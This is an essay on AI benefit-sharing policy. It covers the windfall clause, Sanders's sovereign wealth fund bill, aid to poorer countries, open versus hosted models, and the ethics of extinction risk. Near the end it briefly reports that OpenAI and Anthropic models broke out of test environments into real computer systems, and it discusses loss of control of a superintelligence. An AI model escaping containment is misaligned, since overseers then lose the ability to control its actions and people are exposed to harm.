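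The bands grow with the world economy, which is sensible because a profit that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much richer world. But this means the clause could pay out least when people need it most. If AI made the world twice as rich as the OECD forecast and the company still earned $5 trillion, its profit would fall just below the 1 per cent line, and it would owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion. A world that AI had transformed that much would probably also have the most displaced workers. The clause also works badly if several companies share the market. Ten companies that each earned 0.9 per cent of world output would together owe about a twentieth of what one company with the same total profit would.

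Companies might sign because windfall profits are rare. If a company has a 1 per cent chance of reaching that $5 trillion by 2060, and would then pay $488 billion every year, the promise has an expected cost of about $650 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. That is roughly 60 per cent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. In return, the company might win goodwill from customers and from engineers who prefer responsible employers, and governments might be slower to tax it heavily or seize its assets. These benefits would start at once, even though the company might never have to pay.

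O'Keefe and colleagues found a precedent in the uranium trade. The mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits in the Belgian Congo while the United States was developing the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare because it feared criticism and nationalisation. The governor declined to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits.

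Companies can make this promise more easily early on, because its expected cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interest, so they would find the clause harder to justify if the company expected to earn trillions.

Once a company had signed, a careful contract could block the obvious ways to avoid paying. It could count the profits of subsidiaries and, if the company sold its AI to a rival that had not signed, count the sale price as profit too. Company law already restricts directors from paying shareholders money that the company owes to others. O'Keefe and colleagues also think that American courts would treat the promise as binding and judge the directors by its expected cost on the day they made it. *England & Wales & Windfalls* identifies several differences in English law that could make a clause hard to enforce there. A company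 that rich might also find loopholes, wear down its opponents in court or bribe officials. One suggested remedy is to give the organisations that distribute the money access to the company's AI for use in litigation.

A more immediate difficulty is that the clause could steer investment towards less public-spirited companies. If only one of two competing companies has promised to give away part of its windfall, investors can expect more from the other, which could help that company win. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying in shares instead of cash and offering new investors a superior class of share. In *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, a former equity analyst replies that paying in shares makes little difference.

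The disadvantage disappears if the promise takes effect only when every competitor has signed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this arrangement with a mathematical model of a race between AI companies. Each company has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with nothing. If the winner avoids one, it gets a prize worth 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a company minds a rival winning. The higher *e* is, the more a company gains by cutting safety to get ahead.

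If the winner has to give away much of the prize, companies have less to gain from winning and choose more safety. In the main example, with two companies and *e* set at 0.5, the model's formula gives a 23 per cent chance of disaster without a clause and no chance if the winner gives away the whole prize. Both companies gain by signing if they consider the donation at most about 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. The incentive to sign generally grows as the race becomes more dangerous. Companies that learn partway through who is ahead would rarely prefer to scrap the clause, although the leader would want a weaker one.

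These results depend on very large donations. A pledge of a tenth of the prize, roughly what the company with $5 trillion would owe, lowers the chance of disaster in the same example only from 23 to 21 or 22 per cent. The model also assumes that a disaster would hurt every company equally. If the pledge requires everyone to sign, a single state-backed laboratory could block it by refusing.

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's profit cap, which limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, which fits O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that companies would become less willing to make such commitments as large profits came closer.

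### Sanders's plan for public ownership

A government can take a share for the public without the companies' consent. On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate. Any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the public owned half of the company. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving existing shareholders' stakes. Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but it would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its staff, to keep the public's share at half. The bill covers AI data centres, the chips inside them, large AI models and advanced robots. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

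Sanders argues that AI companies built their systems from humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should own part of the result. He cites the funds that Norway and Alaska built with oil money. Leddy, in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, reports an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven points out that those funds hold revenue from resources that governments already owned or controlled. The comparison is also imperfect because burning oil uses it up, while training AI on a book leaves the book available to everyone else. Sanders can still argue that the companies took something valuable without paying for it, which is a reason for some compensation, though not obviously for giving the public half of each company.

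Under the sovereign wealth fund Sanders proposed, seven commissioners would vote the public's shares in AI companies. The president would nominate them from lists supplied by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would place representatives on company boards to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even where this cost other shareholders money. With exactly half of the votes, the commissioners could block a decision but could not pass one without other shareholders. Sanders told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

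*An End to AI Competition*, a critique from the American Action Forum, argues that representatives with identical goals on every board would tend to vote alike, so companies that should compete might act together. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but a court would probably struggle to distinguish forbidden coordination from seven people pursuing the same lawful goals at every company.

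Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and could pay more than $1,000 to everyone in America. The per-person figure is correct for an annual payout of 5 per cent, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each US resident. Dividing the same amount equally among everyone on Earth would give each person about $43 a year.

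The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs, on direct payments and on needs such as health care, education and housing, but it does not guarantee anyone a payment. Any money Congress spent on those needs would leave less for direct payments. The fund would not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders has acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. If they paid out only 1 per cent of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, about $200 for each American.

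If valuations halved, the fund would be worth $3.5 trillion. The yearly amount would fall to $175 billion, about $500 for each American or $21 for each person on Earth. Because the fund would own half of each company, it would bear half of any fall in value, and families who relied on the payments would lose income. Alaska's dividend, for example, dropped from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 the next year. Senator Bernie Sanders's office claims that in a downturn "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government", which is true in that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares and the bill bans bailouts from the fund. The tax itself might also lower valuations if investors expected the commission to put other goals ahead of profit.

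The payments would give the government a reason to protect AI companies. If Congress passed a safety law that reduced the companies' value by a fifth, the money available for payments would also fall by $70 billion a year, or about $800 for a family of four. DeHaven warns that a government cannot stay neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. The commissioners would have some independence, since they would serve five-year terms and could be dismissed only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct. But Congress would still write the safety laws, and its members would need votes from people who received the payments.

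Shareholders would also have a strong incentive to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues expected that if the American government took shares in AI companies, it might face a legal challenge for taking property without compensation. A bill that calls the transfer a tax may have a better chance in court, but if judges required compensation near market value, the public would lose most of the gain.

### Smaller stakes, taxes and shares for sale

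The companies' own proposals would cost them less. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, including people who own no investments. Corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week* describes a nationally managed fund that would hold a range of assets and get part of its initial money from AI companies. OpenAI also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on companies' AI earnings, according to The Decoder. A fund with small stakes in many companies would be steadier than Sanders's and would give the government less reason to favour AI developers. But it would benefit less from an AI boom and give the public little say over any one company.

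Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts more weight on taxes. In a June 2026 essay he wrote that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. Fortune (2026) reports that he suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, funded by taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Anthropic has separately proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away most of their shares, though they would choose who benefits. Taxes leave the shares and the votes with private owners. They still make the government depend somewhat on AI profits, as corporate income tax already does, but much less than owning half the industry would.

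President Donald Trump has also discussed public stakes, saying in June 2026 that he would soon meet AI companies about an arrangement in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner". He had called for a national wealth fund in February 2025, and the government has since acquired shares in steel, rare-earth and chip companies. DeHaven notes that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. Trump's remarks left open who would vote the AI shares. If the White House voted them, a president could use the votes to reward friendly companies and punish others, with none of the limits in Sanders's bill.

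Bostrom has proposed a different approach, open global investment, in which private companies would develop advanced AI under government supervision and people anywhere in the world could buy shares in them. Other countries would then gain if the leading companies did well, and might have less reason to race against them. But only people with savings can buy shares, and someone who lives on less than $3 a day has nothing to spare. Investors who pay the market price are also being compensated for taking a risk, rather than receiving a share of the profits as a right.

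| Proposal | Who is included | Who controls the shares | Government's motive to protect AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Potentially everyone | Existing owners | Weak |
| Sanders's fund | People in the United States | A seven-member commission votes half | Strong |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | US citizens | Existing owners keep most; the fund holds small stakes | Moderate |
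| Amodei's taxes and income support | People in the country that collects the tax | Existing owners | Moderate |
| Trump's public stakes | The American public | Undecided | Depends on the size of the stakes |
| Open global investment | Anyone who can afford shares | Private shareholders worldwide | Weak to moderate |

None of these proposals would give a poor person outside the United States an enforceable claim. The windfall clause comes closest, but it would help such a person only if companies sign it and the people who distribute the money decide to spend it abroad. Sanders argues that AI belongs partly to the public because it draws on the knowledge of humanity, but it is not clear why that would entitle only people in America to the payments.

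### Sharing ownership early or taxing wealth later

Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who research AI policy, argue that the public should get its share before AI wealth concentrates. If a few owners become extremely rich first, they can use their money to fight any later attempt to tax it, while workers who are no longer needed will have lost the power to strike. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the same difficulty with taxing a windfall after it has been earned. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* supports wider ownership on the related ground that wealth will mostly go to those who "own the robots".

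The argument about political power is strong, but a government that acts early has to guess which companies will earn the largest profits, and some of today's leaders may fail. Share prices already reflect hopes of enormous earnings, so a government that bought shares at those prices could expect to do about as well as any other investor, and might do much worse. A free transfer like Sanders's avoids the risk of overpaying, but it may discourage people from funding future companies. A government that waits can tax the companies that succeeded and use the money to help people who lost work.

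Early ownership also might not last, since a future Congress could sell the fund's shares or stop the payments, just as it could cut a tax. Alaska's experience is somewhat reassuring, because the state has paid its dividend for decades, though the amounts have varied widely. A modest fund with varied investments, combined with taxes that rise with profits, would probably lose less than Sanders's plan if AI fell short of expectations, but it would do much less for people whose main concern is who makes the decisions.

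Roll Call judged Sanders's bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If the bill, S. 4825, has not passed when the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it. OpenAI received more than 400 responses to its policy ideas and by June was considering whom to fund to develop them. The Windfall Trust, which grew out of the idea of a fund belonging to everyone on Earth, has published a guide to possible policies. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* reports that most governments are only beginning to consider the problem and that very few policymakers are working on specific responses.

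## Sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries

The plans now under discussion in the United States for sharing AI profits would mostly help Americans. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) warns that inequalities in access to computing power could deepen if only the countries where AI companies are headquartered can claim a share. People in other countries supply labour, data and raw materials for AI systems. International benefit sharing is the usual name for deliberate efforts to bring AI, or the wealth it creates, to other countries sooner than markets would. The need for it depends on how far behind poorer countries are and how fast they are catching up.

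### The gap between countries

About 6.8 billion people, roughly five-sixths of humanity, live in low- and middle-income countries, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that these countries hold only 23 per cent of the world's data centre capacity. Per person, they have about a sixteenth of the capacity that rich countries have. Because the group includes China, most of its members are further behind than this average suggests. Five American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which is more than Argentina's annual GDP.

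AI use is also very uneven, and is lowest in the poorest countries. The last column of this table multiplies the other two to estimate how many people in each group had started using ChatGPT by April 2025.

| Country income group | People who use the internet | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT | Share of the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 93% | 25% | About 1 in 4 |
| Lower-middle | 54% | 4.7% | About 1 in 40 |
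| Low | 27% | 0.7% | About 1 in 500 |

AI use has grown a lot since then, and the figures exclude rival chatbots that may be more popular in some poorer countries. Still, lack of internet access explains only part of the gap. Among people already online, ChatGPT use was about 35 times as common in rich countries as in the poorest ones.

Price is one likely reason. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025). Free versions limit how much people can use them. Other obstacles have little to do with AI companies. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32 per cent of rural schools lack regular electricity, 68 per cent lack a consistent internet connection, and 89 per cent of ten-year-olds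 cannot read and understand a simple text.

Markets are nevertheless spreading AI faster than they spread earlier inventions. The steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. In a World Bank survey, about a fifth of small firms in six developing countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, had adopted AI chatbots, compared with a quarter of firms in the United States. Dennis and colleagues therefore take seriously the objection that benefit sharing may be unnecessary. The objection is fairly strong for a shopkeeper in Mexico with a smartphone, but much weaker for low-income countries, where hardly anyone had adopted ChatGPT more than two years after its launch.

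Even people who can use AI may gain little from a tool designed for another country. One system that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 per cent of the images that nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. Tools that fit local conditions can work very well. Rori, a mathematics tutor that pupils in Ghana use by text message on basic phones, produced nearly a year's worth of learning over eight months for about $5 a pupil. But an AI business adviser on WhatsApp in Kenya helped only the owners whose businesses were already doing well. Good evidence of this kind is scarce. The World Bank found that only 0.2 per cent of articles on AI in health care measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of their care.

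### Dearer phones and fewer call-centre jobs

The growth of AI can also hurt people who never use it, by making cheap phones scarcer. Data centres need the same memory chips as phones, and AI orders and supply agreements now take up about half of the available capacity. The market researcher IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026).

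That fall of two-thirds overstates how many people will go without a phone. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026. A $170 phone would then cost $219, so it would no longer count as under $200 but would still be on sale. But the extra $49 is more than two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day, and IDC expects total phone shipments to fall in both years. For many poor people, a phone is their only computer, so building data centres in rich countries may be delaying their access to AI.

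The effect on jobs is less clear. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its peak of December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that the firm studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

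The Philippines, which depends heavily on this work, seems to be an exception. Its industry association says contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). The association has an incentive to sound optimistic, and its figure covers back-office work as well as calls. But both findings could be true, because companies that cut staff in rich countries may be moving some of the remaining work to cheaper ones. That could protect Filipino workers for a few years, but it might not protect them from better chatbots later.

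The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in rich ones. It could make workers more productive in a further 16.2 per cent of jobs in poorer countries, close to the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. Poorer countries appear less exposed to automation mainly because so many of their people do manual work, but the exposed jobs include many of the office jobs that have let people there enter the middle class.

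### Resources, access and money

Dennis and colleagues group the proposals by what each would share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or the money AI makes.

The resources include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train a model. Several governments could pay for a common pool of computers, much as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN, or a donor could buy cloud computing for developers in Ghana. Each resource has limited use without the others. For example, a country can do little with chips if its engineers have left. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there.

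Access to AI is cheaper to share because the recipients do not have to build anything. Companies could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do, or governments could subsidise the price, as donors do with vaccines. Lower prices would tempt customers in rich countries to claim they are in poorer ones. AI companies that already sell below cost to attract users may also have little room to cut prices further.

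Money is the most flexible benefit to share, because recipients can spend it on AI or on clean water. It could come from company promises such as the windfall clause, from taxes on AI profits that pay for more foreign aid, or from an international fund that owns shares in AI companies. Such a fund would pay the most when AI companies were doing best, which might also be when AI was displacing the most workers. But the record of foreign aid is discouraging. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income. Donors would also have to agree on a formula for dividing the money. Equal shares per country would greatly favour small countries, while equal shares per person would send much of the money to India and China.

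People support benefit sharing for different reasons, and the best option depends on the reason. Some want to reduce poverty, including those who think everyone is owed a benefit from AI. Others want poorer countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves, which Dennis and colleagues call technological self-determination. The governments of leading AI countries may want allies, export markets or cooperation on safety.

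| What is shared | Aim it serves best | Aim it serves badly | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Self-determination | Quick relief of poverty | May help people build dangerous systems |
| Access | Growth, and influence for the provider | Self-determination, if the provider can withdraw it | Misuse, and weak electricity and internet supply |
| Money | Relief of poverty | Self-determination in AI, unless recipients spend it on that | Donors' unwillingness to pay |

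*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Oxford's AI governance initiative, describes a framework that combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation, meaning efforts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. GovAI's definition of benefit-sharing covers any effort to speed up international access, and Dennis and colleagues then treat danger as a possible side effect. Adan and colleagues instead build fairness and safety into the definition, so a company that gave the world a model useful for making weapons would not be sharing a benefit. This is a sensible way to plan a programme, but it gives a lot of power to whoever decides which capabilities are too dangerous. At present, the countries with the expertise to decide are mostly the ones that own the technology.

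### Models to download and models to rent

Safety and independence conflict most sharply over the form of access. A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Or it can offer hosted access, keeping the model on its own computers and answering requests over the internet.

The main argument for downloadable models is that nobody can take them away. A health ministry in Nairobi could adapt one to Swahili medical notes without sending the notes abroad, and keep using the model if relations with the developer's country broke down. The World Bank cites Latam-GPT and South-East Asia's SEA-LION as regional models that sometimes do better in local languages than the largest global ones. Small models can also run without the internet. Nuru, which works offline on a phone, diagnosed diseased leaves better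 than agricultural advisers did.

AI companies already block entire countries from using their hosted models. In January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded Syria from their chatbots, and Anthropic also excluded Libya and Myanmar. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7 group of rich democracies to establish enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access. Such guarantees would help, but it is hard to see who could enforce them against the United States if its government decided that national security required cutting off access.

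Those who favour hosted access reply that once a model is published, its developer cannot withdraw the copies or see who is using them, even if the model turns out to help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. Poor countries might suffer most from the resulting attacks. Rich countries have more than 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while only six low-income countries have a team in the leading international forum for such work.

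Hosting a model does not prevent misuse. In 2025 a cyberespionage group used Anthropic's Claude, a hosted model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. In December of that year hackers used Claude against Mexican government agencies and stole 150 gigabytes of data. But a company that hosts a model can at least detect some attacks and close the accounts, which it could not do with copies on other people's computers. This evidence favours hosting for the most dangerous capabilities, though it does not show that every downloadable model is a serious threat.

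Chinese companies have complicated the choice by publishing the strongest downloadable models, which are some months behind the best American systems. The World Bank lists DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen among the models that developers in poorer countries can adapt. American companies use Chinese models too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The two committee chairs behind the report warn that removing the models later would take years. If companies that can easily afford American systems choose Chinese ones because they are cheap and easy to customise, a start-up in Lagos has even stronger reasons to choose them.

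An American company that keeps its weights private no longer prevents poorer countries from running capable models themselves. Its decision mostly affects whose models they run. Keeping a dangerous capability out of all downloadable models would require China's cooperation.

Downloading a model also gives a country less independence than it may seem to. Large models need expensive chips to run, and the developer can decide not to publish the next version. According to the World Bank, the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. The Bank advises governments to make sure their systems can work with several suppliers, which would give them some protection whether they rent or download.

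*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use benefit sharing in diplomacy, suggests compromises. American developers could share models built for one purpose, such as health care, or general models that are one to three generations old. They could also filter the models' answers and monitor how people use them. An older or narrower model would probably be good enough for tutoring or diagnosing crop diseases, so most poor users would lose little.

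The compromise becomes less convincing as AI improves, because a model three generations old may soon be able to do things that look too dangerous to release today. A delay helps if people use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model could find. Security teams in poorer countries would need early access to the same tools, or the delay would mostly protect the countries that already had them. Waiting only postpones the danger where no good defence exists, as may be true of some biological weapons.

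### Exchanging benefits for safety

Countries with leading AI companies might share benefits in return for safety commitments. Every country gains if all follow common safety rules, but each may be tempted to ignore the rules and let its own companies move faster. If only countries that follow the rules can use the best systems, a country loses more by breaking them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international partnership that would offer its members safe AI technology in exchange for stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Dennis and colleagues compare such bargains to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to limit the spread of weapons.

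Sharing can also make a race less dangerous, because a country that expects to benefit whoever wins has less reason to cut corners on safety. Bova and colleagues favour large donations from the winning company for the same reason. Sharing money makes losing less painful without helping the loser catch up, but sharing the technology itself could bring a distant competitor close enough to think it could win, and so lead it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

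The bigger problem is trust. Suppose a government values its own AI programme at $10 billion, and a rival offers it $15 billion worth of AI services over the next decade if it closes the programme permanently. The offer is worth accepting only if the government thinks the chance of delivery is above about 67 per cent. If the rival puts $6 billion into an account from which it cannot withdraw the money, the required chance falls to about 44 per cent, because only the other $9 billion is still in doubt.

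*Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends deposits of this kind, along with treaties, outside inspection, agreed penalties and small reversible steps. Reversible steps would let a country pause its programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the other side broke its word. The essay also warns that these measures may fail, because a country with extremely advanced AI might become so rich and well defended that no penalty could hurt it. If others expect this, they may refuse even a deal that would benefit everyone.

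It is also hard for a provider to make a believable promise while keeping control. Hosted access is attractive to the provider because the provider can end it, but this gives the recipient reason to doubt the promise. Permanent gifts, such as chips or a model's weights, are more believable but may strengthen a rival. The essay uses the term "power-sharing" for gifts that significantly change the balance of power between two countries, and argues that only such gifts might persuade a country like China to give up an advanced AI programme.

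Supporters of a treaty restricting advanced AI could reassure sceptical countries by making the promised benefits as precise as the restrictions. One draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would limit the computing power behind advanced AI, but its only provision on benefits is that governments "collaborate in good-faith" on measures to distribute them globally. Countries that signed would accept a definite limit without knowing what they would receive in return.

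Bargaining also raises a problem of fairness because it rewards countries that have something to trade, such as an AI programme, a large market or a place in the chip supply chain. Malawi has no advanced AI programme to close, so a purely strategic donor would have little reason to offer it much. Trading benefits for safety could reduce risks for everyone, including Malawians, and still send most of the benefits to middle-income countries and rivals. Donors who care about poverty would need a separate programme.

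### Whose influence grows

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that benefit sharing is on course to strengthen the United States and China rather than the countries it is meant to help. They cite two earlier disappointments. Poorer countries have supplied genetic material for medical research but have usually failed to get a share of the resulting products, despite several international agreements. The United Nations called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most countries still depend on the space powers.

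The governments involved are fairly open about their strategic aims. China lists "shared benefits" among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. Trump administration officials have described access to American AI as a way to counter rivals in emerging markets. A provider could require a country to use only its cloud services, forbid it to develop competing models, or threaten to withdraw support before an important United Nations vote. Clare, Manning and Dennis observe that a leading AI country might see the resulting dependence as an advantage.

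Benefits shared for selfish reasons can still be valuable. The Marshall Plan strengthened American alliances and created markets for American goods, but it also helped Western Europe recover from the Second World War. Recipients should care more about the conditions than about the donor's motives. Competition between two suppliers may let them negotiate better conditions. Wiaterek and Snoeij think India could do this because it is OpenAI's second-largest market, and they want poorer countries to look for similar strengths in regional alliances. A small country with few customers has much less to bargain with, and could lose one supplier's goodwill by choosing the other.

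### What governments have paid for

Governments have spent little on sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries relative to how much they talk about it. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed £80 million, about $100 million, to AI for development in Africa. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged another $100 million for AI training and access in developing countries. Together the two pledges come to about three cents per person in low- and middle-income countries, and the money may not all be spent. America's export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

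Private investment can be larger. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, which includes support for local AI developers. But companies invest where they expect a return, so such investment is unlikely to reach the poorest countries first.

The United Nations has mostly offered forums for discussion rather than funds. Its members agreed to one such forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In November 2026, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* was still proposing AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, along with controlled flows of computing power across borders.

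Some developing countries are paying for their own computers. India plans to provide more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, as public infrastructure. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI* (2026) reports that an Indian speaker also proposed a platform called Maitri for shared access at a session in February 2026. Few poor countries could copy India's plan. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warns that high public debt leaves governments little room for expensive AI industries, and recommends that they help businesses use existing tools instead.

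The most useful spending for the poorest countries may be on basic infrastructure such as electricity. The World Bank and its partners aim to bring electricity to 300 million people in sub-Saharan Africa by 2030, which would give them lighting and refrigeration even if AI helps them less than the World Bank expects. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with AI tools for health, farming and education, because these spread few dangerous capabilities and can begin without a treaty.

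## Who may expose others to catastrophic risk

People in a village in Niger can receive none of the benefits of advanced AI and still be exposed to its dangers. If a company built a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, and then lost control of it, the AI could kill billions of people who had never used the company's products. Critics of the AI industry argue that a few companies have no right to risk everyone's lives without their consent.

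Some of these critics have worked at the companies. Jacob Coxon did research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, then resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. The computer scientist Stuart Russell blames governments, calling it "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on earth (Fortune, 2026).

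Hubinger put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. This is a personal judgement, which nobody can check as an airline checks its crash rate. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports the estimate but worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Companies can evidently lose control of a model temporarily, but causing human extinction would take far more than that.

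People who agree about the size of the danger may still disagree about whether to accept it, because they stand to gain very different amounts. An executive with shares in an AI company could become a billionaire if all goes well, while a farmer in Niger might get nothing, yet both would die in an extinction. *Ethical Risk for AI* (Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes between people who decide on a risk, people who benefit from it and people who are exposed to it. The executive belongs to all three groups and the farmer only to the last. The paper uses the term "domination", from republican political theory, for relationships in which one person's decisions can harm another who has no say in them.

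### The arithmetic of a 1 per cent risk

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver. You are riding with two family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and Häggström points out that the driver, unlike the AI companies, at least asked.

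If an AI project has a 1 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, its expected death toll is 82 million, roughly as many as died in the Second World War. This average is a little misleading, because the project would kill either everybody or nobody. Each person faces a 1 per cent risk of death.

Regulators have long had to decide how much risk a business may impose on its neighbours. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats, as a guideline, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should have to tolerate from an activity that serves the wider interest of society. A 1 per cent risk in a single year is a hundred times that limit, and the same risk spread over ten years is ten times the limit. Hubinger's estimate works out at about a hundred times the limit in every year of the decade.

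HSE is stricter still about accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that would kill 50 or more as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. These limits are only a rough guide to AI, because they apply to things like chemical plants, for which engineers have accident records. HSE sets them on the public's behalf, without needing the consent of each person who lives near a plant.

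The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much higher risk. He coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and put his own at 2 per cent because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström objects that a company could apply the same limit to every new model. If each release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

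### Justifying a risk to each person

Adding up expected deaths is a utilitarian way to judge a risk, and it can justify sacrificing a few people for small benefits to many. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed an alternative called contractualism, which holds that an action is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection decides the matter. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people slight discomfort. The ten million may not pool their objections, and Bob's is far stronger than any one of theirs.

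This seems to suit the critics of AI companies, who do not think a billion people's convenience can justify somebody's death. But most harmful actions only risk harming someone, and contractualists disagree about how to count a risk. On the ex ante view, people judge a policy by the prospects it gives them beforehand, so they must discount a possible death by how unlikely it is. On the ex post view, the eventual victim's full loss counts, even if nobody can yet say who the victim will be.

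The philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a vaccine example, which Rüger (2018) sets out in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the others.

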